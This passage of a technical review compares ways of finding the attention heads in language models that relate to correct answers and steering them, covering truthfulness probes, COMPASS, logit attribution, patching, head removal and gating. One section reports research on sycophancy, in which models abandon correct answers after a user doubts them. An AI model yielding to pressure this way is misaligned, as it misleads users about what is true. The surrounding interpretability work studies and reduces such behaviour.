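The table shows the original results for LLaMA-7B and for Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of it that other groups fine-tuned to follow instructions. The generation score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always answering "I have no comment". In the multiple-choice test, the model gets a question right if it assigns the highest probability to a true answer.

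| Model | Generation score before | After steering | Multiple choice before | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 42.3% | 25.7% | 28.8% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% | 27.8% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% | 33.3% | 38.9% |

Alpaca's score doubled, which explains much of the attention the method received, but multiple-choice accuracy rose by only three to six points. The edit changed what the models wrote far more than which of the given answers they ranked first. It may therefore have worked partly by making them more cautious, and stronger steering did produce more "no comment" replies. Simple prompting was also competitive at the time. With 5% of the questions available as data, putting worked examples in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's score to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering and 51.4% for both.

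The choice of heads and the choice of direction contributed separately. On LLaMA-7B, steering along the difference of means gave the 42.3% in the table, while the probe's own direction gave 34.8% and a random direction 31.2%. The probes were therefore more useful for ranking heads than for deciding how to move them. Editing every head gave at best 35.4%, so restricting the edit to a few heads helped, but this doesn't show that the probes picked the right ones. Testing that would require a comparison with 48 heads chosen at random.

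Li and colleagues also applied the edit, without retuning it, to three other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. These gains are modest, but they suggest that the edit does more than exploit quirks of TruthfulQA.

### Heads for sycophancy

Researchers have since used the same procedure to look for heads behind other behaviours. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of sycophancy in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user doubts it. The model answers a TruthfulQA question, the user replies with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answers again. The probes learned to distinguish dialogues in which the model retracted its correct answer from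 those in which it kept it.

In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on MLP outputs. Probes on attention heads scored high only for a small group in the middle layers. Accuracy alone would favor intervening on the residual stream. Genadi and colleagues steered the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the heads, and measured how often the model switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user challenged it.

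| Change to the model | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in the heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction in the MLP layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in the selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

The selected heads gave the best result in both models, but the evidence is much stronger for Llama. The reported percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that was the test set, Gemma went from reversing 35 of 86 correct first answers to reversing 31 of 90, which could easily be chance. Llama went from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84. About a third of Llama's improvement also appeared with a random direction, so some of it came from disturbing the heads, regardless of direction.

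The stream probes may be almost perfectly accurate simply because they detect apologies. In the example that Genadi and colleagues give, the sycophantic reply opens with an apology and the other does not. Steering against apologies would not necessarily make a model keep its answer. The head probes could have the same problem, but the successful steering in Llama is better evidence than their accuracy that they detect more than apologies.

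The sparse pattern depends partly on the type of probe. When Genadi and colleagues used small neural networks instead of linear classifiers, more heads scored high, and steering with the resulting directions worked less well in Gemma. Chance-level scores for most heads therefore mean that a linear classifier finds little in them.

Using the heads and directions from TruthfulQA also reduced reversals on other questions, but unevenly. Gemma's reversal rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Llama's fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC. An instruction to stay truthful lowered Llama's rate on MMLU slightly more, to 58.3%.

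Genadi and colleagues then compared these heads with the ones that a truthfulness probe selects in Gemma-3-4B. About a third of the top 32 were the same, whereas two random sets of 32 from the model's 272 heads would share only about four. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of direction was −0.22. Because the sycophancy direction points toward giving in, the negative value means that resisting the user and being truthful are slightly aligned. Steering for truthfulness made both the first and second answers more accurate but left the rate of reversals unchanged. A search for "correctness" can therefore select different heads depending on whether the incorrect answers come from misconceptions or from social pressure.

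### Heads for theory of mind

The study closest to the paired design is *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else wants or believes. It used EgoToM, a benchmark of first-person videos with multiple-choice questions about the camera wearer's goal, beliefs and next action. The study kept the video the same and varied only the answer, using the correct answer as the positive example and the incorrect options as negative ones. The incorrect options are plausible answers to the same question, much as in nearest-neighbour pairs.

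They trained a probe for every head and found that the heads that separated correct from incorrect answers were concentrated in the middle layers. They then trained a second set of probes to distinguish the original video from a version with small distortions designed to mislead the model. The heads that detected these distortions were spread across the network. The choice of contrast therefore affects both which heads score high and how concentrated they are.

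For the intervention, Liu and colleagues selected 64 heads for each purpose. Different wrong answers produced quite different head outputs, so a single average direction from incorrect to correct did not suit the answer pairs. Instead, they grouped each head's outputs for wrong answers into clusters and trained a small network for each cluster to move those outputs toward the outputs for correct answers. They used 30% of the questions for this and tested on the other 70%.

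| Change to LLaVA-Next-Video-7B | Goal | Belief | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 38.9% | 24.0% |
| Random vectors | 62.1% | 39.2% | 25.4% |
| Correction from distorted videos only | 73.2% | 39.2% | 25.3% |
| Correction from answer pairs only | 72.6% | 45.3% | 29.0% |
| Both corrections | 74.5% | 45.3% | 29.7% |
| Both corrections, reversed | 50.6% | 20.6% | 10.1% |

The answer pairs produced nearly all of the improvement on beliefs and actions, where the model has to infer more than the video shows. Random vectors had almost no effect, and reversing the correction made performance much worse, so the learned directions mattered. As with Inference-Time Intervention, these controls test the direction and not the choice of heads. The gain on next actions is also small in absolute terms, about 14 more correct answers out of 248.

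A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, gained more, from 43.6% to 59.8% on beliefs and from 37.1% to 57.3% on actions. Without retraining, the corrections also raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on belief questions in a second benchmark, MMToM-QA, from 47.0% to 64.3%. Corrections learned on that benchmark raised it to 70.7%.

### Heads that related models share

If particular heads carry information about correctness, mostly the same heads should carry it after fine-tuning. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truth Stays in the Family* by comparing base models with versions that others had adapted to follow instructions or process images. They gave each model a passage or an image, a question, and either a faithful or a made-up answer. Each head's "Truth Score" is the accuracy of its probe, averaged over five splits of the data.

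Within a model family, the scores of corresponding heads correlated at 0.77 to 0.98. When Choi and colleagues probed Vicuna-7B and its image-processing descendants on different datasets, the correlations were still 0.51 to 0.64. Between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, which another company trained separately, they were only 0.04 to 0.08.

Fine-tuning changed the attention weights very little. The average difference was about 0.03 within the Vicuna family, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. Models with nearly the same weights produce nearly the same head outputs, so the high correlations are expected. They still show that the ranking is a stable property of the network and not an accident of one probe's training. The low correlation with Mistral is harder to interpret because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so Mistral could have equally good heads in other positions.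 When Choi and colleagues rotated Vicuna's probe vectors to line up with Mistral's, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.31, which suggests that the two models share some structure.

However, the scores may not measure individual heads. The appendix describes taking the vector after the output projection and cutting it into equal pieces, one per head, but the projection has already mixed all the heads into each piece. If this description is exact, each score measures a slice of the layer's combined output. The correlations within a family would remain, but they would not show that models inherit particular heads.

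Choi and colleagues also used the scores to change the models. They multiplied each piece by $1 + \lambda s$, where $s$ is its normalised score and $\lambda$ sets the strength, so that high-scoring pieces contribute more. The results were mixed. On HaluEval, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 35.0% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell slightly for Vicuna-7B, from 38.9% to 38.5%. Vicuna reached 48.5% with scores from LLaMA2-7B, the model it was fine-tuned from. All of these are below the 50% expected from guessing, though Qwen reached 58.9% when the probes had ten times as much data. Scores from a text model also improved some of the image-processing models built from it. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that mention a non-existent object fell from 23.0% to 17.4%, and a medical model's accuracy on 500 questions about lung scans rose from 48.8% to 55.0%.

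The same study includes a newer test of Inference-Time Intervention on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, with GPT-5.1 as the grader. The method raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA only from 56.4% to 57.6% and informativeness from 25.6% to 27.8%. These results do not contradict the original 2023 figures, because the model and grading differ, but they suggest that the large gains for Alpaca and Vicuna are not typical.

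### Do truth directions generalise?

The most serious objection to probe searches is that a probe may learn only what correct answers look like in one dataset. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA using the head outputs of LLaMA2-7B-Chat. It reached 82.3% on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3%.

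In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined when such failures occur. They trained probes on the residual stream at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements about cities and arithmetic. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 it ranked negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. The early probes had learned a pattern that reverses when a sentence contains "not". In the middle layers, the same training data produced a direction that worked for both kinds of sentence.

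The truth direction can also depend on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost at right angles in many layers. Task difficulty can matter too. A probe trained on counting how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was there, but along another direction. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

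These experiments did not test single heads, but the heads take their input from the same stream and could easily have the same problem. *Inference-Time Intervention* measured the heads only at the end of a plain question and answer. A different prompt or multi-step questions might change both the directions and the ranking of the heads.

Attention patterns give a similar result. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) predicts correctness from the entropy of each head's attention, which is high when a head spreads its attention widely. A probe trained on these entropies beat their plain average by 0.141 AUROC on the dataset it was trained on, but by only 0.001 on other datasets, so what it had learned about weighting the heads did not carry over. Probes on hidden states lost even more AUROC when moved to a new dataset, 0.299 compared with 0.131 for the entropy probe.

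Supporters of probes can reply that the mistake is training on a single dataset. Liu and colleagues (2024) also combined 41 datasets and trained a probe on all the data for each of the model's 1,024 heads. They then picked the best one or two heads for each dataset and trained a final probe on the outputs of all the selected heads. On eight datasets from types of task that were absent from training, the final probe averaged about 70% accuracy, compared with 65% for asking the model. For Mistral-7B the figures were 77% and 59%, but for LLaMA2-13B-Chat they were 74% and 73%. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, while adding more types of task generally helped. Probes on head outputs also did at least three points better than probes on the residual stream.

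This is good evidence that many tasks share some information about correctness. It may overstate how much they share, because GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many of the datasets, and a probe could transfer partly by detecting machine-written errors. The reply also changes the original claim. The final probe could draw on several dozen heads, because the best head for one dataset was not always the best for another.

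Poulis and colleagues also found that some probes transferred well. A probe trained on one-step arithmetic, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the factual statements at layer 25, and close to 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge correctness. Arithmetic and geography share little vocabulary, so a word-level shortcut is an unlikely explanation.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It proposes that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions, so a probe may find either kind depending on its training data. The paper also reports that the general directions did not steer the models' behaviour, and suggests this may be because a general direction is a combination of specific ones and only the specific ones affect the output. If so, training on more varied data would make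 a probe better at detecting errors but less useful for finding the heads that produce an answer. The paper also found that post-training (the later stages that turn a model into an assistant) makes sycophantic lying more distinct from other kinds of falsehood, which fits the limited overlap that Genadi and colleagues observed.

A probe trained on geography may fail on arithmetic even if the search found the right head, though, because the same head could carry correctness along a different direction for each task. To test whether the same heads matter for both tasks, researchers would need to train new probes on arithmetic and check whether the same heads rank highest. Choi and colleagues found correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 across datasets, which suggests that rankings partly carry over, though it is unclear whether they measured individual heads.

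## The case for choosing heads by their effect on the output

An alternative to a probe search is to rank heads by their effect on the answer. The argument for this is that many heads' outputs contain information about correctness, but only a few of those heads use it to affect the answer. Because heads share their input, traces of the same information may appear in dozens of head outputs without influencing the next token. On this view, a difference that a probe can read is at most preliminary evidence that a head matters, so the search should measure influence directly.

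### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers per position, and raising the second one raises the score of the correct answer. The answer direction is then (0, 1). After the output projection, head A's average output for correct cases differs from its average for incorrect cases by (0.4, 0). Head B's differs by (0.1, 0.3).

If both outputs also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction, the best linear probe is right about 84% of the time on head A and 79% on head B, so a probe search would rank A first. The direct effect on the answer is the dot product of each difference with (0, 1), which is 0 for A and 0.3 for B. A search by direct effect would choose B and discard A.

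However, head A may affect the answer through later layers. Suppose a later MLP adds twice the first number to the second. Head A then raises the answer by 0.8 in total, while head B raises it by 0.5, of which 0.3 is direct and 0.2 comes through the MLP. A direct effect of zero therefore rules out only the direct path. Indirect effects matter less near the end of the network, where few components remain to transform a head's output.

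### How COMPASS chooses heads

COMPASS, the method of Dutta and colleagues, applies this reasoning to mathematical problems. It looks for the heads where steering should do most to make a correct reply more likely:

1. Give the model each training problem with a prompt that asks for the answer directly. Grade the reply, and record every head's output at the last token of the prompt.
2. For each head, take the difference of means between correct and incorrect cases and scale it to length 1. This gives the direction $\theta$.
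3. Multiply $\theta$ by $\sigma$, the head's standard deviation along it, as in Inference-Time Intervention. After the output projection, this gives $W_O\,\sigma\theta$, the vector that steering adds to the residual stream per unit of strength.
4. Count how often each token opens a correct reply and how often it opens an incorrect one. The difference between the two sets of frequencies is $\Delta p$.
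5. Score each head by how far its steering vector raises the tokens that open correct replies.
6. Steer the eight highest-scoring heads in a group of late layers.

The score in step 5 is:

$$s = \langle W_U^{\top}\Delta p,\; W_O\,\sigma\theta \rangle$$

The matrix $W_U$ contains the unembedding vectors of all the tokens, so $W_U^{\top}\Delta p$ is a weighted sum of them. A token's weight is positive if it opens correct replies more often than incorrect ones, and negative if the opposite is true. The score is direct logit attribution applied to the planned edit instead of the head's own output.

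Scaling $\theta$ to length 1 discards the size of the difference between correct and incorrect cases. A head with almost identical means for the two still gets a direction of length 1, and it can score high if its outputs vary widely along that direction for other reasons. With the unscaled difference of means, the score would instead measure how much the head's change in output between incorrect and correct cases favours the tokens that open correct replies. The correct and incorrect cases also come from different problems, so either score may partly reflect how hard the problems are.

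The score doesn't account for what later layers do to a head's contribution, so Dutta and colleagues do not compare it across the whole network. They add up the positive scores in each layer. The totals are close to zero in the first two thirds of the network and rise sharply in the last few layers. They then try several groups of late layers and several steering strengths on 300 separate problems and keep the best combination. In the configuration they plot for Llama-3.1-8B, the best group was the final layer alone, and for Qwen3-4B, it was the last two layers.

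### Results and controls

The table shows accuracy on three sets of math problems. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school-level word problems, and MATH-500 is harder. For the probe-chosen heads, Dutta and colleagues steered the eight heads whose probes were most accurate, also along the difference of means.

| Model and test | Direct answer | Probe-chosen heads | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8% | 73.8% | 83.7% |
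| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 81.0% | 68.7% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4% | 23.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2% | 71.9% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, SVAMP | 81.0% | 44.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 55.2% | 30.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | 49.4% | 22.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemma4-12B, SVAMP | 74.7% | 64.0% | 79.3% |
| Gemma4-12B, MATH-500 | 68.4% | 30.3% | 79.8% |

COMPASS improved all nine results, while steering the probe-chosen heads made eight of them worse. This is the clearest evidence that the most readable heads can be poor places to intervene. The size of the losses is harder to interpret because Dutta and colleagues tried only strengths from 8 to 32 standard deviations for the probe-chosen heads. They reported the best result, so even the best of these settings did harm, but weaker steering of the same heads might have done less damage or even helped.

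The two methods also searched different parts of the network. The probe search could choose heads from any layer, while COMPASS used late layers that had already worked well on the 300 problems. Some of COMPASS's advantage may come from the layers rather than the choice of heads within them. Steering the heads whose probes performed best in those same late layers would separate the two explanations.

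A control with random heads partly addresses this. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.8% on MATH-500 in this experiment. It reached 45.0% with the chosen heads, 41.1% with eight random heads from the same layers, and 39.7% with the chosen heads and a random direction. The order is what the method predicts, but the chosen heads beat the random ones by only about 20 problems out of 500. This combination of model and test also had the smallest gain in the main table, so a similar control on GSM8K would be more informative.

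The effect was concentrated in a few heads. On GSM8K, steering only the highest-scoring head raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, and steering all eight raised it to 83.7%. Reversing the direction lowered accuracy to 46.8%, and in Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 it lowered accuracy from 53.8% to 28.0%. The edits also raised accuracy on new problems without retuning. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 71.1% for Llama and from 65.6% to 80.4% for Qwen. On HARP, which contains competition problems, Qwen gained 13.7 points but Llama gained only 1.2.

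### Correctness or a cue to show the working

COMPASS may find heads that influence whether the model works the problem out in writing, rather than heads that contain the correct answer. In the example that Dutta and colleagues plot, correct replies tend to open with "To", which often begins a derivation, such as "To find the total milk collected, we need to calculate…". Incorrect replies tend to open with "$", which usually begins a formula or a bare result.

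The model's replies support this reading. One problem is to find how much milk Mary collects from 30 sheep if half give 1 kg and half give 2 kg. Without steering, Llama answers "15 kg". With steering, it calculates 15 kg and 30 kg separately and adds them to get 45 kg. Replies were longer with steering in all nine combinations of model and test. Gemma's average reply on SVAMP grew from 3 tokens to 51, and Qwen's on GSM8K from 68 to 138. An ordinary prompt to reason step by step also raised Llama's score on GSM8K to 83.4%, almost the same as with COMPASS.

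Longer replies do not explain all the gains. Gemma's score on MATH-500 rose by 11.4 points, while its average reply grew only from 347 to 366 tokens. The average could stay about the same, though, even if the model changed which problems it works through.

The edit in Llama is in the final attention layer, which is further evidence. No attention heads come after it, so it can affect the rest of the reply only by changing which tokens the model chooses. As with Inference-Time Intervention, a fixed steering vector can't supply the answers, so the gain must come from the tokens the model generates and then uses as context.

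Dutta and colleagues also describe the effect as prompting the model to derive an answer instead of stating one. The disagreement is over the name "correctness direction". When a prompt asks for a direct answer, replies that show some working are probably correct more often. The difference of means would then separate problems where the model is about to derive an answer from those where it is about to state one. The result for the reversed direction fits this explanation, because discouraging derivation would lower accuracy.

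A simple test would be to start the unsteered model's reply with the word "To" and let it continue. If accuracy rises as much as it does with COMPASS, the chosen heads mainly control how the reply begins. The published controls vary the heads, the direction, its sign and the layers, but not the opening word.

COMPASS is still good evidence that choosing heads by their effect on the output finds useful places to steer. Finding the heads behind a factual answer requires a different target. For the prompt "The capital of Australia is", one could replace $W_U^{\top}\Delta p$ with the unembedding vector of "Canberra" minus that of "Sydney", so that the score measures a head's effect on the choice between the two answers.

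### Contributions to the answer token

Another method scores each head by what it adds to the answer token in a normal run, without steering. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) does this for questions about a long text in which only one short passage, the "needle", is relevant. The answer depends on the meaning of the passage, so the model cannot find it by matching words.

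Earlier methods looked for heads that attend to the needle and copy a word from it. Gema and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is the name "Yuki". One gives the phrase an attention weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the score of "Yuki", while the other gives it only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to the score. The example resembles that of heads A and B above, with attention in place of a probe.

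Their measure is direct logit attribution for the answer token, split by position $j$ in the text:

$$\phi_j = w_j\; u_{\text{answer}} \cdot W_O v_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value vector and $u_{\text{answer}}$ the unembedding vector of the answer token. A head's score is the sum of $\phi_j$ over the needle minus the average contribution from the rest of the text, scaled to the needle's length. The subtraction cancels the contribution of a head that raises the answer's logit equally from every position, for example because the answer is a common word.

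In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the copying criterion left it at 0.292, and disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. The model still recalled stored facts and did simple arithmetic at near-normal levels, so disabling the highest-scoring heads caused no general damage. The heads that retrieve an answer from a text appear to be largely separate from those that recall one from training, so a search using questions about a supplied passage may miss the heads that matter when the model answers from memory.

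The result could be circular, because removing heads that add to the answer's logit is bound to lower that logit. Gema and colleagues therefore disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which also contribute heavily to the answer's logit, but mostly from outside the needle. Performance stayed close to normal, so the source of a head's contribution matters as well as its size.

They also replaced $\phi_j$ with the attention weight alone and kept the rest of the calculation. This simpler score was worse in three of the six models, about equal in two and better in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, disabling the top 20 heads chosen by the attention score lowered the overlap to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for those chosen by the full score. Overall, measuring what a head writes made the search more reliable.

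The score has two weaknesses for choosing between similar answers. It uses only the correct token, so a head that raises "Canberra" and "Sydney" equally can still score high. Subtracting the head's contribution to "Sydney" would solve this. The score also counts only the head's direct path to the output. Gema and colleagues compared their top ten heads with the top ten from activation patching in two models, and found only two heads in common in one model and three in the other. They conclude that their method finds heads that matter as a group but may not matter individually.

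### Gradients on correct and incorrect answers

A gradient shows how much a small change in a head's output would change the answer's probability, including any effect through later layers. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *HICD*, calculate gradients for both correct and incorrect answers to the same question. HICD stands for Hallucination-Inducing via Attention Dispersion for Contrastive Decoding. A head's importance for a set of question-answer pairs $D$ is:

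$$I_h(D) = \mathrm{mean}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h}\right|$$

Here $A_h$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. The absolute value removes the sign, so a head that pushes toward the correct answer can get the same importance as one that pushes against it. The gradient also measures how sensitive the loss is to the head's output, rather than how much the head contributes. If a head's output is the same for "Canberra" and "Sydney", it cannot explain the model's preference between them, even if its gradient is large.

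Jiang and colleagues combine the two importances into one score:

$$S_h = I_h(\text{correct}) - s\,\left[I_h(\text{correct}) - I_h(\text{incorrect})\right]$$

They tune the number $s$. The formula is equivalent to $(1-s)$ times a head's importance for correct answers plus $s$ times its importance for incorrect ones. For any $s$ between 0 and 1, being important for either raises a head's score, so the score selects heads that matter to answering in general. They describe the method differently, as favouring heads that contribute to correct outputs over heads that lead to incorrect ones.

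That may be enough for their purpose, which is to make a worse version of the model and steer away from it. They force the selected heads to attend equally to all earlier tokens and run the damaged model alongside the original. They then multiply the original log-probabilities by $1+\alpha$ and subtract $\alpha$ times the damaged ones. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, the original model gives "Canberra" 50% and "Sydney" 40%, and the damaged model gives them 30% and 60%. The combined scores favour "Canberra" over "Sydney" by about 3.1 to 1, up from 1.25 to 1 in the original model.

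With LLaMA-7B, this raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage, from 77.6% to 84.2%. Removing the selected heads instead of spreading their attention gave 80.4%. Heads chosen on other datasets gave between 80.4% and 83.4%, so part of the benefit does not require task-specific heads. On TruthfulQA, the share of questions where a true answer ranked first rose only from 23.6% to 25.5%.

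### Patching when the answer is a long response

The methods that target a single token do not suit answers whose quality depends on many words. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) use the probability of a whole response instead. They give a model two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and save both responses. They then run the prose prompt with one head's output replaced by its output from the verse prompt. The head's score is the log-probability that this patched run gives the verse response minus the log-probability it gives the prose response.

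They tested three ways of measuring the effect: activation patching, as just described; attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the result of every patch at once; and setting each head to zero. They then used the selected heads to steer three models toward verse, refusal or less flattering feedback, with three steering techniques. Another language model judged the replies, and a reply counted as a success only if it had the intended property and was fluent and relevant.

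| Way of choosing heads | Average success |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 40% |
| Attribution patching | 40% |
| Probe accuracy | 34% |
| Random choice | 27% |
| Setting heads to zero | 26% |

Both forms of patching beat probes on average, but probes were the outright best method in 5 of the 27 combinations of model, task and steering technique. For example, with one technique they gave 45% success for verse in Qwen-14B, compared with 20% for activation patching. The averages cover ten steering strengths and twelve proportions of heads, including 100%. When every head is steered, the choice of heads makes no difference, so including these settings makes the methods look more alike than they are.

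Setting heads to zero also measures an effect on the output, yet it did no better than chance. It shows what the model loses without a head on the prose prompt, whereas patching shows what happens when the model receives the output that the head would produce for verse. Patching is therefore more relevant to steering toward verse. The choice of intervention can matter as much as the choice between probes and interventions.

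Some of the tasks provide little evidence about which heads matter. Steering a random 3% of heads made feedback less flattering in every test case, and for some models and tasks, steering all the heads worked as well as steering a chosen few. Success rates also fell on new datasets, to 10–30% for flattery and 20–80% for verse.

Researchers could use the same approach for long factual answers. For example, they could patch each head from "What is the largest city in Australia?" into "What is the capital of Australia?" and compare the probability of a paragraph about Sydney with the probability of one about Canberra. This would find heads that change the answer, but some would only carry the information that the question asks for a capital. Separating them from heads that carry the city itself would require further prompt pairs.

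### Removing heads in groups

Testing the removal of every head separately is slow, so Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, remove many at once. They set a random 1% to 5% of the heads to zero, measure accuracy on about 100 problems, and repeat this with other random groups. A regression then estimates how much each head contributed to the losses:

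$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

The vector $y$ contains the accuracy measured for each group, and $\beta_0$ is the normal accuracy. The matrix $\Phi$ records which heads were removed, $x$ contains the effect of removing each head, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation these effects don't explain. There are far more heads than measurements, so the regression uses a penalty (the Lasso) that sets most values in $x$ to zero. This works if only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up.

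In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the five heads found this way lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 40.6 percentage points on average and general language performance by only 1.0 point. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points. The largest drop was 60.5 points, in Qwen2.5-7B. For code, the drop in Llama-3.1-8B was 11.7 points.

In one comparison, the method needed 100 evaluations to find heads whose removal lowered GSM8K accuracy by 48.4 points. Testing all 1,024 heads one at a time led to a drop of 47.9 points. A slower search, which repeats the whole process after choosing each head, took 5,120 evaluations and reached 55.4 points. These counts exclude tuning. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 groups with three group sizes. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, more than testing each head once.

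The exact list of heads is less reliable than the drop in accuracy suggests. With 100 evaluations, the method recovered a third of the top five heads found by removing heads one at a time, and with 300 it recovered about half. Two heads accounted for most of the drop in accuracy on GSM8K, and the other heads on the list varied more.

Those two heads also show that a head can be necessary without carrying the answer. Bair and colleagues cite earlier work in which one head attends to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. A model that calculates 17 × 24 needs both numbers, so losing either head would cause an error even if neither contains the product. Some other heads, mostly in the first two layers, are necessary for nearly everything. Removing one made Llama repeat itself or return the same program for every coding question. Bair and colleagues filter these heads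 out before choosing heads for a task.

A search that assumes effects add up can also miss backup heads, because accuracy falls only when a head and its backup are both removed. If each group removes a random 2% of heads, only about one group in 2,500 will include both, so a search with a few hundred groups will probably miss the pair.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, adjust all the heads together. They multiply each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, and train the gates to make the correct text as likely as possible. The model's own weights do not change. They then continue training twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure to keep heads and once with a slight pressure to remove them. If $G^+$ and $G^-$ are a head's gates after these two runs, the pattern gives its role:

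| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ |

A facilitating head stays on even under pressure to remove it, while an interfering head stays off even under pressure to keep it, because the model does better without it. A head that always raised "Sydney" over "Canberra" might be interfering. The compressed sensing search would not select such a head, because it selects only heads whose removal lowers accuracy.

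In four Llama models, Nam and colleagues found that about 26% of heads were facilitating for syntax, 27% for common-sense questions and 53% for mathematics. However, the heads' roles varied between training runs. In Llama-3.1-8B, 68.5% of heads were facilitating for syntax in at least one of ten runs, but only 1.4% were in all ten. When several groups of heads can do the same job, each run may select a different group and label the others irrelevant. A single run can therefore miss a head that carries the answer, so researchers need to compare several runs.

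Gates trained on a whole task also select heads needed for grammar, formatting or understanding the question. The contrastive form of the method addresses this by training one set of gates to preserve performance on one version of a task and destroy it on another. Nam and colleagues used tasks such as finding antonyms, and explained each task either with ten examples or with a written instruction. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When they trained the gates to preserve performance with examples and destroy it with instructions, accuracy on converting singular words to plural fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. The reverse worked less well on the same task, because accuracy with instructions fell to 21% when it should have been preserved.

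Correct and similar incorrect answers could provide the two versions. Gates that make "Canberra" unlikely while keeping "Sydney" likely would point to heads that favour the correct answer. Heads needed to write any city name would stay on, because the model would also need them to write "Sydney". This would still not explain how the selected heads work, a limitation Nam and colleagues acknowledge for both forms of their method.

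### Cost and the order of tests

The methods differ greatly in the computation they need.

| Method | Main computation |
|---|---|
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | One forward pass per example |
| HICD | One forward and one backward pass per question-answer pair |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair |
| COMPASS | One graded reply per training problem, plus repeated tests on 300 problems to choose layers and strength |
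| Causal Head Gating | Minutes of gate training per run, with several runs |
| Compressed sensing | 100 to 400 evaluations on about 100 problems each, for one setting |
| Activation patching | At least one forward pass per head for every pair |

For 1,000 answer pairs and 1,024 heads, activation patching would take more than a million passes through the model, while attribution patching would take about 3,000. Unlike direct logit attribution, attribution patching estimates effects that pass through later layers. It is an approximation, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues note that it is less accurate in the first and last layers.

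A practical search could therefore use attribution patching to choose perhaps 100 heads and then patch each one properly, which takes about 100,000 passes. The shortlist should be generous because Gema and colleagues found little overlap between the top ten heads of two effect-based methods. It could also include the heads with the best probes, since adding them takes little extra compute and a head that one measure ranks low may still matter when patched.

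## The case that single heads are the wrong unit

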